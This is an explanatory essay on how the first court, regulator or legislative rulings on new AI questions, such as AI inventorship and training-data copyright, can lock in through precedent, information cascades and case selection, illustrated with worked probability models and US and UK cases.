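# How the first authoritative rulings on a new AI question shape later law worldwide

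## What a first ruling is, and what it means for a rule to lock in

In September 2020 the High Court in London became the first court to decide whether a patent application can name an AI system as the inventor. The judge held that it cannot, because British patent law requires the inventor to be a person.

That decision is a first ruling, meaning the first decision on a new question by a body with authority to decide it. The body may be a court, a regulator, a legislature or an organisation that writes technical standards. AI raises many such questions in many countries within a few years of each other, because companies offer the same products in all of them. The next body to decide can read the first ruling and cite, copy, adapt or reject it. If enough later bodies build on the first ruling, it can become hard to replace even after its faults are plain.

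### Precedent at home and abroad

In common law systems, such as those of England, the United States and Australia, earlier decisions are a source of law. A decision from a higher court in the same system is normally binding precedent, which a lower court must follow even if the judge thinks it wrong. For example, the High Court's ruling on AI inventors bound officials at the UK patent office, but the Court of Appeal could still overturn it. A decision from another country is persuasive precedent, which a court may follow but need not. Courts also give significant weight to their own past decisions, as the legal scholar Oona Hathaway points out in her 2001 article *Path Dependence in the Law*. In civil law countries such as France and Germany, judges start from a written code and precedent has less formal force, although lower courts seldom depart from a settled line of decisions by the highest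 court.

Only the holding of a decision, the part the court needed to reach its result, is binding. Any further remarks are dicta. The holding in the inventor case was that a machine cannot be the inventor under the British statute. The judge added that he saw nothing improper in an argument that the machine's owner was himself the inventor. The appeal did not raise that question, so the remark was dicta.

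A later court can also distinguish a binding decision, which means declining to apply it because the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters. Suppose a chemist finds a drug with the help of an AI tool and names herself as the inventor on the patent application. A court could decide that an earlier case, in which the applicant credited only the machine, does not cover hers.

No ruling has legal force abroad, since a judge's authority comes from the law of the judge's own country. Judges may still consult foreign rulings when they face the same problem. Sourgens (2016) defends this practice in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, arguing that a court can borrow a foreign standard without adopting the legal principles behind it. One of his examples is the letter of credit, a bank's promise of payment that traders use across borders. Firms write the same private rulebook into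 these deals, and decisions that apply it can inform how American courts develop their own law on letters of credit. Antonin Scalia, the late US Supreme Court justice, opposed the use of contemporary foreign sources in constitutional cases. A first ruling's influence abroad therefore depends partly on how willing courts there are to consult foreign law.

### Courts, regulators, legislatures and standards bodies

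The four kinds of body differ in whom they bind, in speed and in how easily they can change their minds.

| Body | Who must follow its decision | Usual speed | How it can reverse itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The parties and, in common law systems, lower courts | Months to years, and only after someone brings a case | It overrules its earlier decision, where its rules allow, or a higher court does so |
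| Regulator | The company that receives the order, or a whole industry if the regulator issues a general rule | Days or weeks for an urgent order, often years for a full investigation | It withdraws or amends the order; a general rule usually needs a new consultation |
| Legislature | Everyone in its territory, and often foreign firms that sell there | Usually years | It amends or repeals the law by a new vote |
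| Standards body | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a firm's own choice makes the standard compulsory | Often about three years for an international standard | It revises or withdraws the standard, typically at a scheduled review |

A regulator with emergency powers can thus answer a new question years before a court or legislature does. Its orders may then work like precedent even where no doctrine requires it. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* makes this argument about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which has developed privacy law largely case by case. Each new case adapts the last one, and this gradually rules out some policy options. The essay's example is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to destroy algorithms that a company built with data it should not have used. The remedy was new, but the essay warns that it can preserve the agency's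 old theory of what counts as harm.

### Three ways the past steers the law

Path dependence is a process in which earlier steps, and their order, affect the outcome. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which a rule stays because replacing it would be too burdensome, even when people know a better one. Both terms came into legal writing from economics and the other social sciences. Hathaway sorts the ideas behind them into increasing returns, evolution and sequencing.

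Increasing returns means that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this in 1989 with two competing technologies, in a table that the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce. If *n* people have already adopted a technology, its value to the next adopter is:

- Technology A: 10 + 0.1*n*
- Technology B: 4 + 0.3*n*

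The first adopter picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That raises the value of A a little and leaves B at 4, so every later adopter picks A too. By the hundredth adoption A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it.

Hathaway argues that the common law works in a similar way, because each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form. Suppose the first court to interpret a common insurance clause reads it narrowly. Insurers then set prices and lawyers advise clients based on that reading. The next judge can cite the ruling in a paragraph, whereas a fresh analysis might take weeks. As Sourgens summarises this account, the first cases on an issue do more to fix a court's approach than later ones. The judges who decide those first cases cannot foresee or control all the ways later courts will use their words.

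The evolutionary strand, which comes from biology, is the idea that law changes little for long periods and then changes fast, and that what existed before limits what can come next. American product liability is an example. For most of the nineteenth century, a person injured by a defective product could usually sue the manufacturer only if the two had a contract. New York's highest court abandoned that limit in 1916 by widening an older exception for poisons and similar dangers. After California's supreme court made manufacturers liable without proof of fault in 1963, most other states followed within two decades. Hathaway emphasizes these short bursts because they are when sweeping change is possible. A new technology that fits few existing rules may well start such a burst, and the first rulings would then come during it.

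Sequencing is the order in which questions arrive. When three or more people choose among three or more options, the order in which they consider the options can decide the result. *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect* (Stearns, 2013) gives an example from two cases that the US Supreme Court decided on the same day in 1982. Washington and California had each restricted busing, which meant transporting pupils to other schools to integrate them racially. One majority struck down Washington's measure, a different majority upheld California's, and a third, drawn from both, thought the two cases were indistinguishable.

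Only two of those three majorities could prevail. Because the Court issued the rulings together, neither was a precedent for the other, and the justices who wanted the two measures treated alike lost. If the Washington case had come first, those justices would have had reason to follow it and strike down California's measure too. Both measures would have survived if the California case had come first. The same nine justices, with the same views, could therefore have made opposite law depending on which case they decided first.

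Stearns acknowledges ways out of this trap. A justice who foresees it may vote strategically, and the Court chooses most of its cases, although it finds it hard to leave conflicts between lower courts unresolved. Litigants can also exploit the order of cases. Hathaway cites the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which brought its challenges to segregation in a deliberate order leading up to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated public schools. Stearns believes that the rules on who may sue exist partly to make such planning harder, by leaving the timing of cases more to chance.

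### Harmless, unlucky and avoidable persistence

An early choice can persist without being a mistake. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three situations and illustrates them with the contest that VHS won against Beta, a rival home video recorder format.

- In first-degree path dependence, the early choice lasts but does no harm. This would describe the contest if the two formats had been equally good and chance had picked VHS.
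- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. This would be the case if Beta had later improved in ways that early buyers could not foresee. People may regret such an outcome, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not count it as inefficient.
- In third-degree path dependence, people had a better option that was both known and feasible, then or now, and failed to take it.

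Only the third-degree form is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare in markets. Arthur's example produces it by leaving out two ways that technology B could still be adopted. B's owner could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later, and buyers who expected a hundred others to join them would choose B without being paid. The history of video recorders fits their view. Beta had a two-year head start but lost because customers cared that VHS tapes ran longer.

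It is less clear how much of this applies to law. Nobody owns a better legal rule or can get rich by selling it, although a lawyer who proposes a new theory to a court comes close. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that they are less confident that law avoids lock-in "where law evolves from law". As evidence against lock-in, they cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American state statutes for limited liability companies. The states moved strongly towards uniform provisions, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. This is direct evidence against an advantage from coming first, but we can infer little about courts from it because legislatures owe no deference to one another's precedents.

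The second-degree category matters most for AI. The first judge or regulator to face a new system knows little about it, so a ruling that looks poor five years later may have been reasonable at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis take the initial state of knowledge as given, but a public body has some control over it. It can call experts, wait, or decide no more than the case requires. A court that skipped those steps made an avoidable mistake, even if it reasoned well from the information it had.

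Persistence also has value. Sourgens stresses that settled rules let people plan and invest without fear of sudden change, and he would accept some inefficiency for that. *The Path Dependence of the Law* notes that precedent also limits how far judges can adjust to new conditions. It arguably makes them slower to notice that conditions have changed, too, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the result. Hathaway proposes that courts consider loosening their adherence to precedent where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful.

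Some rules are much harder to change than others. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, attributes this to how deeply a rule is embedded, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. The structure and organisation of the legal system can embed it further. For example, the rule that an inventor must be a person is deeply embedded. British law gives the right to a patent primarily to the inventor, and rules about employers, transfers and joint ownership build on that. A legislature that admitted machines as inventors would have to decide who owns what a machine invents, and then review these related rules. Changing a filing fee would be much easier because fewer other rules depend on it.

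### A test for lock-in

The claim that a first ruling has locked in combines claims about other people's decisions, their reasons for those decisions, and costs. Each needs its own evidence.

A first ruling's rule has been adopted when a later body reaches the same answer and uses the same reasoning or wording, or when companies change what they do to comply. Citations alone do not show adoption, since a court may cite a foreign ruling to reject it.

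Later courts may agree with a first ruling because they followed it, or because of a common cause, such as similar statutes or the same lobbying, that led them to the same answer independently. If several countries' patent laws all assume a human inventor, for example, their courts may agree about AI without following a London ruling. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the set of events does. The first ruling has an influence of its own only if a different order would have led to a different result. That can happen through an information cascade, in which each decider follows the earlier ones and sets aside its own evidence. Copied mistakes and borrowed language that fits the local statute badly are good evidence of a cascade.

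**Would leaving the rule now mean giving up more than choosing differently at the start would have?** In Arthur's example, the first adopter would have given up 6 units of value by choosing B (10 minus 4). After a hundred adoptions of A, a single user who switches gives up 16 (20 minus 4). If the loss from leaving is little or no greater than it was at the start, the rule may have lasted simply because people still prefer it. The loss also depends on how many users switch together. If all hundred did, each would gain 14. A legislature can order everyone in its territory to switch together, but no court or parliament can order that for the whole world.

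## Why later courts copy earlier ones

A court that is free to reject an earlier ruling may still follow it as evidence of the right answer, because another court has studied the same question and its answer is probably better than a guess. Judges may also follow earlier rulings to keep the law uniform. But even if judges care only about getting the law right and each acts sensibly, the courts together can still settle on the wrong rule.

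### How an information cascade forms

The simplest model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, applies easily to courts. A legal question has two possible answers, one of them right, and courts decide it one after another. Each court forms its own reading from the evidence and the lawyers' arguments, and that reading is right more often than wrong. A court can see how earlier courts ruled but not what they privately thought.

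The first court has only its own reading of the question, so it follows it. The second court can infer that reading from the ruling. If its own reading agrees, it rules the same way. If its own reading differs, it has one reading for each answer and no reason to prefer either.

If the first two courts both say yes, the third should also say yes, even if its own reading is no, because two readings outweigh one. The fourth court then learns nothing from the third ruling, which would have been yes either way. It faces the same choice with the same evidence and also says yes, as does every court after it, so fifty rulings may rest on the readings of two courts.

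The order of the readings can decide the outcome. If the first four are yes, yes, no and no, the courts settle on yes, but if the same four come in the order no, no, yes and yes, they settle on no.

A consensus produced by a cascade is fragile. Each court that follows it knows that the evidence behind the consensus is only a little better than its own reading, so one new piece of public evidence can make the next court rely on its own judgment again. Later courts can therefore easily abandon a rule that survives only because of a cascade.

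### A worked example

Suppose each court's own reading is right with probability 0.7. A court follows its own reading unless earlier rulings favour one side by at least two, in which case it follows the majority.

A third court does better to follow two earlier rulings that agree, even if its own reading points the other way. The odds start even, and each reading multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 7/3. Two rulings for the same answer put the odds at 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. If the third court's reading disagrees, the odds fall to 7 to 3, so the earlier courts' answer is still 70% likely to be right.

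Let *W* be the probability that the courts settle on the wrong rule. The first two rulings can turn out in three ways:

- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The courts settle on the right rule.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The courts settle on the wrong rule.
- One is right and one is wrong, with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The score is level, so the next court starts afresh and the probability of a wrong outcome is *W* again.

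So *W* = 0.09 + 0.42*W*, which gives *W* = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.155. The courts settle on the wrong rule about 16% of the time.

The probability of a wrong outcome depends heavily on the first ruling. If the first court erred, the second also errs with probability 0.3, and the wrong rule becomes permanent. Otherwise the rulings are tied, and the probability of a wrong outcome returns to *W*. The total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%. If the first court was right, the wrong rule can prevail only if the second court errs and later courts then settle on the wrong rule. That probability is 0.3 × 0.155, or about 5%.

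A first error therefore makes a wrong final rule almost nine times as likely, although the courts still recover more often than not. They have little time to recover because they settle on a rule after two rulings 58% of the time, and within six rulings 93% of the time.

The results depend heavily on how accurate the courts are:

| Probability that a court's own reading is right | Courts settle on the wrong rule | If the first court erred | If the first court was right |
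|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 41% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 11% | 0.1% |

Courts are probably less accurate on new technical questions than on familiar ones. If courts are right 60% of the time, an error by the first court is more likely than not to last.

Courts go wrong more often when they defer to a single earlier ruling. In the example, a court with a contrary reading follows that reading if only one ruling goes against it. Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that such a court tosses a coin, and by their formula the courts then go wrong about 25% of the time. If the second court always deferred, every court would follow the first and the figure would be 30%.

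A small difference in reputation can lead every later court to copy the first. Suppose everyone knows that the first court is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. The second court then always defers to the first, and so do the rest. The courts end up wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when all were equally good. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from following their elders.

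### Six circuits and the Coal Act

In the United States, regional federal appeals courts do not have to follow one another's decisions. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models how they influence each other anyway. Each court has private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law, and also sees how other appeals courts have decided similar cases. As decisions accumulate, courts rely more on them and less on their own information. A shared mistake can then last, because the Supreme Court, which could correct it, rarely reviews a question on which the lower courts agree.

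The paper's real example is a law that six circuits found constitutional before the Supreme Court struck down one of its basic provisions. The Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992 fits that description. The Act required companies that had signed wage agreements with the miners' union to pay for retired miners' health care, even if the companies had since left the industry. Eastern Enterprises left in 1965, but the government still assigned it more than 1,000 retirees.

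In 1995 and 1996 five circuits rejected constitutional challenges to the Act, and the Supreme Court declined to review at least three of those decisions. The First Circuit then rejected Eastern's own challenge in *Eastern Enterprises v. Chater* (1997). Judge Bruce Selya called the constitutional arguments "retreads" and wrote of the earlier rulings, "Although these decisions are not binding upon us, we find them convincing." Fourteen months later, in 1998, the Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit's decision by five votes to four.

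The circuits may have agreed because of a common cause, even though their agreement looks like a cascade. American courts strongly presume that economic laws are constitutional. The First Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had not struck down a purely economic law on the relevant due process grounds in more than 60 years. A court that took this record seriously would probably have upheld the Act even if it had read no other circuit's opinion. The First Circuit also gave detailed reasons of its own.

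It is also debatable whether the circuits misread the Constitution, though they did fail to predict the Supreme Court's decision, which is what counts as an error in the model. Four justices held that the Act unconstitutionally took Eastern's property. *Nontraditional Takings and the Coal Act* (1999) points out that the lower courts in the case had relied more heavily on due process. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, rejected the property argument and relied on due process. The four dissenters would have upheld the Act, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the circuit judges' consensus was more accurate than the majority's view.

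Agreement among courts deserves more weight when each court reached its answer independently. In the worked example, six matching rulings are 99% likely to be right if all six courts read the law independently, but 84% likely if the last four followed the first two. Bruhl's *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (2014) considers the wisdom of crowds as a possible reason for the Supreme Court to give weight to lower courts' decisions. That reason is much weaker if the lower courts copied one another.

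### What the example leaves out

The worked example assumes that the courts' readings are independent. In practice, the same companies may appear in many cases with the same lawyers and expert witnesses. Courts that hear the same flawed testimony will tend to make the same mistake, so the true error rate could be well above 16%.

The example also assumes that all courts are looking for the same answer. Courts in different countries apply different statutes, so two courts that disagree may both be right. A foreign ruling is therefore weaker evidence than a domestic one, and a sensible court will follow it less readily. Binding precedent makes courts more likely to copy, because later courts never learn what the judges it binds would have decided on their own.

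Real courts also have more than two options. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) describes judges who have to understand a dispute, find the doctrine that resolves it and state that doctrine for future cases, all at once. More options can reveal what each court thought, through small differences between rulings, but they can also hide it.

A cautious first ruling can start a cascade as easily as a bold one. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this by adding a compromise halfway between the two answers. They measure error as the squared distance from the right answer, so the wrong answer has an error of 1 and the compromise always has an error of 0.25. A first court whose reading is right with probability 0.7 expects an error of 0.3 if it follows that reading, so it chooses the compromise whatever the reading is. Later courts learn nothing from the ruling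 and choose the compromise too.

Finally, the example treats accuracy as fixed, although a court can raise its own by investigating more.

### Whether written reasons prevent cascades

The legal scholar Eric Talley argued in 1999 that cascades among courts require conditions that seldom hold. An important reason is that courts publish opinions as well as results. A judge who reluctantly follows two earlier rulings can write that she finds the question close, and the next judge can take that into account. If every opinion fully disclosed the court's own reading, evidence would keep accumulating and later courts would almost surely reach the right answer.

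This objection is strong for many legal questions, including some about AI. For example, whether the word "inventor" in a patent statute covers a machine depends on the statute's wording and structure, which any later judge can read. The first court's opinion sets out nearly everything it relied on, so a later judge can spot a weak argument in it.

The objection is weaker when the answer depends on how a new technology works. Suppose a court must decide whether an AI model contains copies of the texts it was trained on. The court hears expert witnesses for several days and describes their evidence in a few paragraphs. A later judge cannot easily tell from this summary how well the experts stood up to questioning, or whether a different test would have given a different result. Judges also write opinions to justify their decisions, so they have little reason to report that they were only 70%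 sure. Even if an opinion includes such nuances, a busy court may give more weight to the result.

Partial disclosure may not be enough to stop the copying. Suppose each court learns the private reading of the court just before it but knows older cases only by their results. If the first three readings all favour yes, the fifth court will say yes even if its own reading and its predecessor's are both no. It can work out that the third reading must have been yes, because otherwise the fourth court would have said no. It therefore counts three readings for yes and two for no. Every later court also says yes, however many contrary readings accumulate.

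Rapid technical change makes later courts less likely to copy earlier ones. Each new case can bring new experts and a newer AI system, and a judge may reasonably doubt that an old finding still applies. In the worked example, a court whose own reading conflicts with two earlier rulings should trust its reading if it thinks there is more than a 21% chance that the right answer has changed. Cascades are therefore most likely for technical findings about systems that have changed little since the first case.

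### Judges who want to stand out

The judges in these models want to decide correctly. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, assumes instead that a judge wants others to think her able, perhaps to win promotion. Able judges have accurate readings of their own, so they depend less on earlier decisions. Contradicting those decisions therefore signals ability, and less able judges do it too. Judges then depart from earlier decisions too often, which is the opposite of herding.

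In Levy's model, earlier decisions point to the right answer with probability *q*, and the judge's own reading is right with probability *t*, which only she knows. When the two conflict, her reading is more likely to be right only if *t* is greater than *q*. If *q* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.75, a judge who cared only about being right would follow the earlier decisions, but a careerist might contradict them.

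Fear of reversal discourages a judge from breaking with earlier rulings. The losing side is more likely to appeal a ruling that does so, and a reversal would expose her mistake. The least able judges run the greatest risk of reversal, so they cannot fully imitate the most able.

This restraint depends on who decides promotions. Levy finds that judges behave more efficiently when the people who promote them are outsiders to the law, who learn the right answer only if someone appeals. If senior judges decided promotions, they could check any decision themselves, so a judge who followed earlier rulings would be no safer from exposure than one who contradicted them.

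A careerist judge might help later courts even if she decides her own case badly, because departing from earlier rulings can reveal a reading of the law that would otherwise stay hidden. Bikhchandani and colleagues find a similar benefit in overconfident people, who pass on more of their own information because they trust it too much. The benefit shrinks if later courts suspect that the judge was only trying to impress. Theory cannot settle whether judges copy too much or too little overall, because that depends on how they behave in practice.

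### Whether to wait for more courts

The standard remedy for premature agreement is percolation, in which a higher court lets several lower courts decide a question independently before ruling on it. *Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021) gives examples from the US Supreme Court. In *Box v. Planned Parenthood*, an abortion case, the Court declined to answer one question because it expected further percolation to help. Justice Clarence Thomas has complained that nationwide injunctions, which let a single judge block a policy across the country, prevent percolation.

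One argument for waiting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If decision-makers judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each of the 13 US federal appeals courts decided independently and was right 70% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 16% in the cascade. But with only five courts, the majority would also be wrong about 16% of the time, so a short wait might gain nothing.

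The theorem also does not guarantee these gains if the courts copy one another. *Courts of Many Minds* (2011) uses it to examine arguments for relying on past and foreign courts, and considers what happens when earlier courts influence later ones. Percolation needs judges who are willing to disagree, and a higher court cannot ensure this just by waiting.

Coenen and Davis distinguish this informational argument from an institutional one, that percolation helps the federal court system as a whole work well. They conclude that both arguments have significant limits and that their strength depends heavily on the issue.

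Courts have reason to settle a question early because people need to plan. *Iron-ing out Circuit Splits* points out that disagreements between circuits make federal law less uniform and predictable. During a split, an AI company might be liable in one region for a service that is lawful in the next. The company could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but then one court would in effect set the rule for the whole country.

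The Supreme Court can also take a long time to resolve a split between appeals courts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), the Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, while the appeals courts issue thousands of precedential decisions a year. According to *Which Splits?*, the Court is increasingly likely to leave splits unresolved and spends much of its limited docket on cases that do not involve one.

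Whether courts should settle a question now or wait depends on how much harm a wrong rule would do and how much they would learn in the meantime. Almost any clear rule might do for the wording of labels on AI-generated images, so courts would gain little by waiting for a better one. Waiting makes more sense for the question of who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, because a bad rule could do a lot of harm and courts still have much to learn about such systems.

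Courts can reduce the conflict between uniformity and independent judgment. A judge who follows an earlier ruling for the sake of uniformity can still explain how she would have decided the question without it. The parties then get a consistent rule, and a higher court or legislature gets an independent reading to weigh later.

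## How carefully the first court investigates

A first court can lower its risk of error by spending more time and money on the question before it rules. Whether it does so depends partly on how much a mistake would harm the court later.

Chen and Eraslan model this choice in *Learning While Setting Precedents* (2020). A judge faces a series of cases that differ along one scale, such as how many months an employment contract bars a worker from joining a competitor. Bans up to some length are acceptable and longer ones are harmful, but the judge does not know what that length is. In each case she can spend resources to find out, or rule without investigating.

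If precedent binds the judge, then once she has permitted a 12-month ban she must permit every shorter one, and once she has forbidden a 24-month ban she must forbid every longer one, even if she learns that she was wrong. If precedent does not bind her, she can correct her mistakes.

### Why binding precedent makes early judges careful

Chen and Eraslan also solve a simpler version with two kinds of case. In an invented example, suppose every contract has a ban of either 6 or 24 months, and the two are equally common. The longest acceptable ban is 3, 12 or 36 months, with equal probability. A judge who has not investigated does best to permit the short bans and forbid the long ones, and each guess has a one in three chance of being wrong. A mistake causes a loss of 3 for a short ban and 6 for a long one, so the average loss from a guess is 1 or 2. The judge gives each case 90% of the weight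 of the one before it, so an average loss of 1 in every future case is equivalent to a loss of 9 today.

Say that an investigation costs 12 and the first case is about a short ban.

- If precedent does not bind, the judge guesses. She can investigate when the first long ban arrives and then correct her rule on short bans too. Her expected total cost is about 11.6, slightly less than the cost of investigating now.
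- If precedent binds, a guess fixes the rule on short bans permanently. A later investigation could improve only her rulings on long bans, which is worth 11, so she would never pay 12 for it. She would go on guessing at a total cost of 14.5. It is cheaper to investigate at once.

Binding precedent therefore makes the judge more careful in the first case and less careful in later ones. Chen and Eraslan prove that this pattern also holds for a full range of cases. As precedents accumulate, they settle more cases in advance, and the judge gains nothing by investigating a case whose result she cannot change.

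The judge herself always prefers to be free of precedent. But society bears the cost of her mistakes and, in the model, none of the cost of her investigations. If only the quality of the rulings counts, the better system depends on how expensive it is to investigate:

| Cost of investigating | If precedent binds, the judge investigates | If it does not bind, she investigates | System with better rulings |
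|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | In the first case | In the first case | No difference |
| 10 to 14.5 | In the first case | When the first long ban arrives | Binding |
| 14.5 to 15.5 | In the first case, but only if it is about a long ban | When the first long ban arrives | Nonbinding |
| Above 15.5 | Never | Never | No difference |

In this example, binding precedent is better over a wider range of investigation costs, but where it is worse, the harm is larger than the benefit elsewhere. When the first case is about a short ban and investigating costs 12, binding precedent saves society an expected loss of 1.8 from wrong rulings. When investigating costs 15, the judge guesses and, under binding precedent, must follow that guess in later cases, so the expected loss is 14.5, compared with 1.8 without binding precedent.

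All the cut-offs in the table rise in proportion to the harm mistakes cause, which is why Chen and Eraslan conclude that binding precedent tends to suit important decisions. New questions about AI may be important, but they are also expensive to investigate, because experts disagree and companies hold much of the evidence. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect careful first rulings on AI.

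The result also depends on judges caring about future cases. If each judge cares only about her own case, binding precedent doesn't make her investigate more carefully, and it prevents later courts from correcting her mistakes. If judges have different politics, one may also slant a binding ruling to constrain her successors.

Publishing decisions, like binding precedent, can give an agency more reason to get the early ones right, because it may look unfair if it later treats a similar case differently. Some Australian universities, for example, publish their decisions on credit for courses taken elsewhere. A data protection regulator that announces its first order against an AI company faces the same pressure, although an urgent order leaves it little time to investigate.

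### Mistakes that other countries copy

The judge in the model investigates to avoid mistakes that she would have to repeat. The model includes no foreign courts, but it suggests that she has little reason to consider the harm her mistakes would do to people in another country if a court there copied her ruling.

Suppose an investigation in the example costs 20. The judge will not investigate, because her own country loses at most 15.5 if she guesses. If courts in two similar countries copied all her rulings, the three countries together would lose up to 46.5, more than twice the cost of the investigation, but no single court would have enough reason to pay for it.

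How carefully the first judge investigates matters most where an information cascade is likely, because later courts may then repeat any mistake she makes. She may take more care if she wants an international reputation. Foreign courts can protect themselves by checking how thoroughly she investigated.

### Why the best next case is rarely the closest call

In Chen and Eraslan's main model, a single threshold divides all the cases, so one thorough investigation settles everything. Callander and Clark instead assume that the link between facts and legal outcomes is irregular. They place cases along a line, with similar facts close together, and give each case a legal score. Courts should permit conduct that scores above zero and forbid conduct that scores below it. The score tends to fall from left to right, but it moves up and down along the way, like a share price. A high court can discover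 a case's exact score only by hearing that case.

The high court hears few cases, and lower courts decide the rest by analogy. Their best estimate of a new case's score lies on a straight line between the scores of the nearest precedents on either side. Suppose the high court has found a score of +2 at position 0 and −6 at position 10. The line crosses zero at position 2.5, so lower courts permit conduct to the left of that point and forbid conduct to the right.

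The high court now wants to hear the case that will most reduce the lower courts' mistakes. The closest call is at 2.5, where the lower courts are as likely to be wrong as right. But a precedent is fairly near, so the true score is probably not far from zero and a mistake would do limited harm. The most novel case is at 5, as far as possible from both precedents. Its score is the most uncertain, but the estimate is −2, so the lower courts are probably right to forbid the conduct.

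Callander and Clark prove that the most useful case lies strictly between the closest call and the most novel case. Mistakes there are fairly likely and fairly serious, and a ruling improves decisions in many neighbouring cases. The closest call and the most novel case coincide only if one precedent is exactly as far above zero as the other is below it, which has a probability of zero.

When a court's only ruling in a new area of law permitted the conduct at issue, the best next case is one it expects to decide the other way. The boundary between lawful and unlawful conduct then lies somewhere between the two cases. For example, a court that has allowed a company to train an AI model on lawfully bought books would learn less from a nearly identical case than from one it expects the company to lose.

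The order of cases matters because each result changes which case is most useful next. When two precedents both permit the conduct in question, lower courts permit everything between them. If the high court then hears a case in the middle and finds a score below zero, it creates an exception with two new boundaries. If it hears a case elsewhere, the lower courts may go on permitting harmful conduct for years. In the model, doctrine can grow more complicated but never simpler.

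This is a limited form of path dependence. Two high courts that end up with the same ten precedents give lower courts the same rule, in whatever order they heard the cases. Early cases shape doctrine only by influencing which cases the court hears later. In the model, the high court also never misreads a case it hears, so in practice early mistakes would add to the path dependence.

### Who picks the first case

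In Callander and Clark's model, the high court can choose from the full range of cases, but the first court to face a question about AI usually has to take the dispute that a litigant brings.

Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argues that American lawsuits over generative AI already work as a form of regulation. She examines fourteen private suits filed by October 2023, most of them about copyright. She worries that the plaintiffs are mainly people in commercially valuable fields, such as established authors and artists. Others may have trouble getting a hearing. In a suit against the software company GitHub, for example, the judge dismissed the privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at issue. Courts could therefore develop detailed law on copyright while saying little about other harms.

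Plaintiffs can often choose their court too, and similar suits tend to gather in a few places. By January 2024, nine copyright suits against OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were before three federal judges, two in northern California and one in New York. Putting related cases before one judge saves work and avoids contradictory rulings, but it meant that those nine suits could produce at most three independent readings of the law at trial level.

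The choice of defendant affects the evidence. Courts rely on the parties for most of their facts, so the judge will find it harder to investigate if the defendant cannot afford good expert witnesses. The defendant's product may also be unusual. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, an early American ruling on training data, was about a legal search tool from a start-up that had already closed.

Settlements further narrow which cases reach judgment. A company facing many similar suits can pay to end those with damaging facts and fight the ones it expects to win. The first judgment then comes from a dispute that suited the company, and the settled cases set no precedent.

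### How an unusual case distorts a rule

Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that the case in front of a judge can mislead her even if nobody chose it strategically. A judge who makes a rule has to imagine all the disputes it will cover, and she is likely to think the one before her is typical. Schauer bases this on psychological research into how people generalise from vivid examples. People who have just lived through a hurricane, for instance, overestimate the chance of another. Warnings do little to remove some of these biases. The judge's duty to do justice between the parties focuses her attention on their dispute even more.

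Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court first set constitutional limits on libel suits. An Alabama official had sued the newspaper over an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement, and a jury had awarded him heavy damages. The Court ruled that officials who sue for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Schauer doubts that the same justices would have adopted this rule in an ordinary libel case, though he does not argue that the rule is wrong.

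According to Schauer, no other country endorsed the rule in the next forty years. Unusual facts may thus shape the law at home for decades but not abroad, where judges are free to reject the rule. Foreign courts may also have rejected this one simply because they give more weight to reputation.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) is closer to the problems that AI raises, because the Supreme Court had to decide how strictly judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing or design defect, although the tyre was bald and had been badly repaired. The Court announced a rule well suited to dubious experts, but had no serious data on how common they were. Schauer acknowledges that he may have picked unrepresentative examples himself, so his cases show that distortion can happen but not how often.

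Defenders of the common law reply that later cases correct early errors. Schauer doubts this because a clear rule discourages the lawsuits that could change it. People who would lose under a clear but mistaken precedent tend to settle or never sue, and most disputes that reach an appeal court concern situations where it is unclear how the rule applies. Companies that expect many similar disputes have more reason to challenge the rule itself, but the case in which a court could correct the mistake may also be unusual.

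### What a concrete case can teach

The traditional argument for making law through cases is that a real dispute shows how a rule affects people, while a legislature has to speculate. This argument is strong for AI because companies keep much of the relevant information private. Solow-Niederman notes that lawsuits can reveal how these companies' systems work and draw lawmakers' attention to new harms. Lawsuits may also be the only practical option when a legislature is deadlocked.

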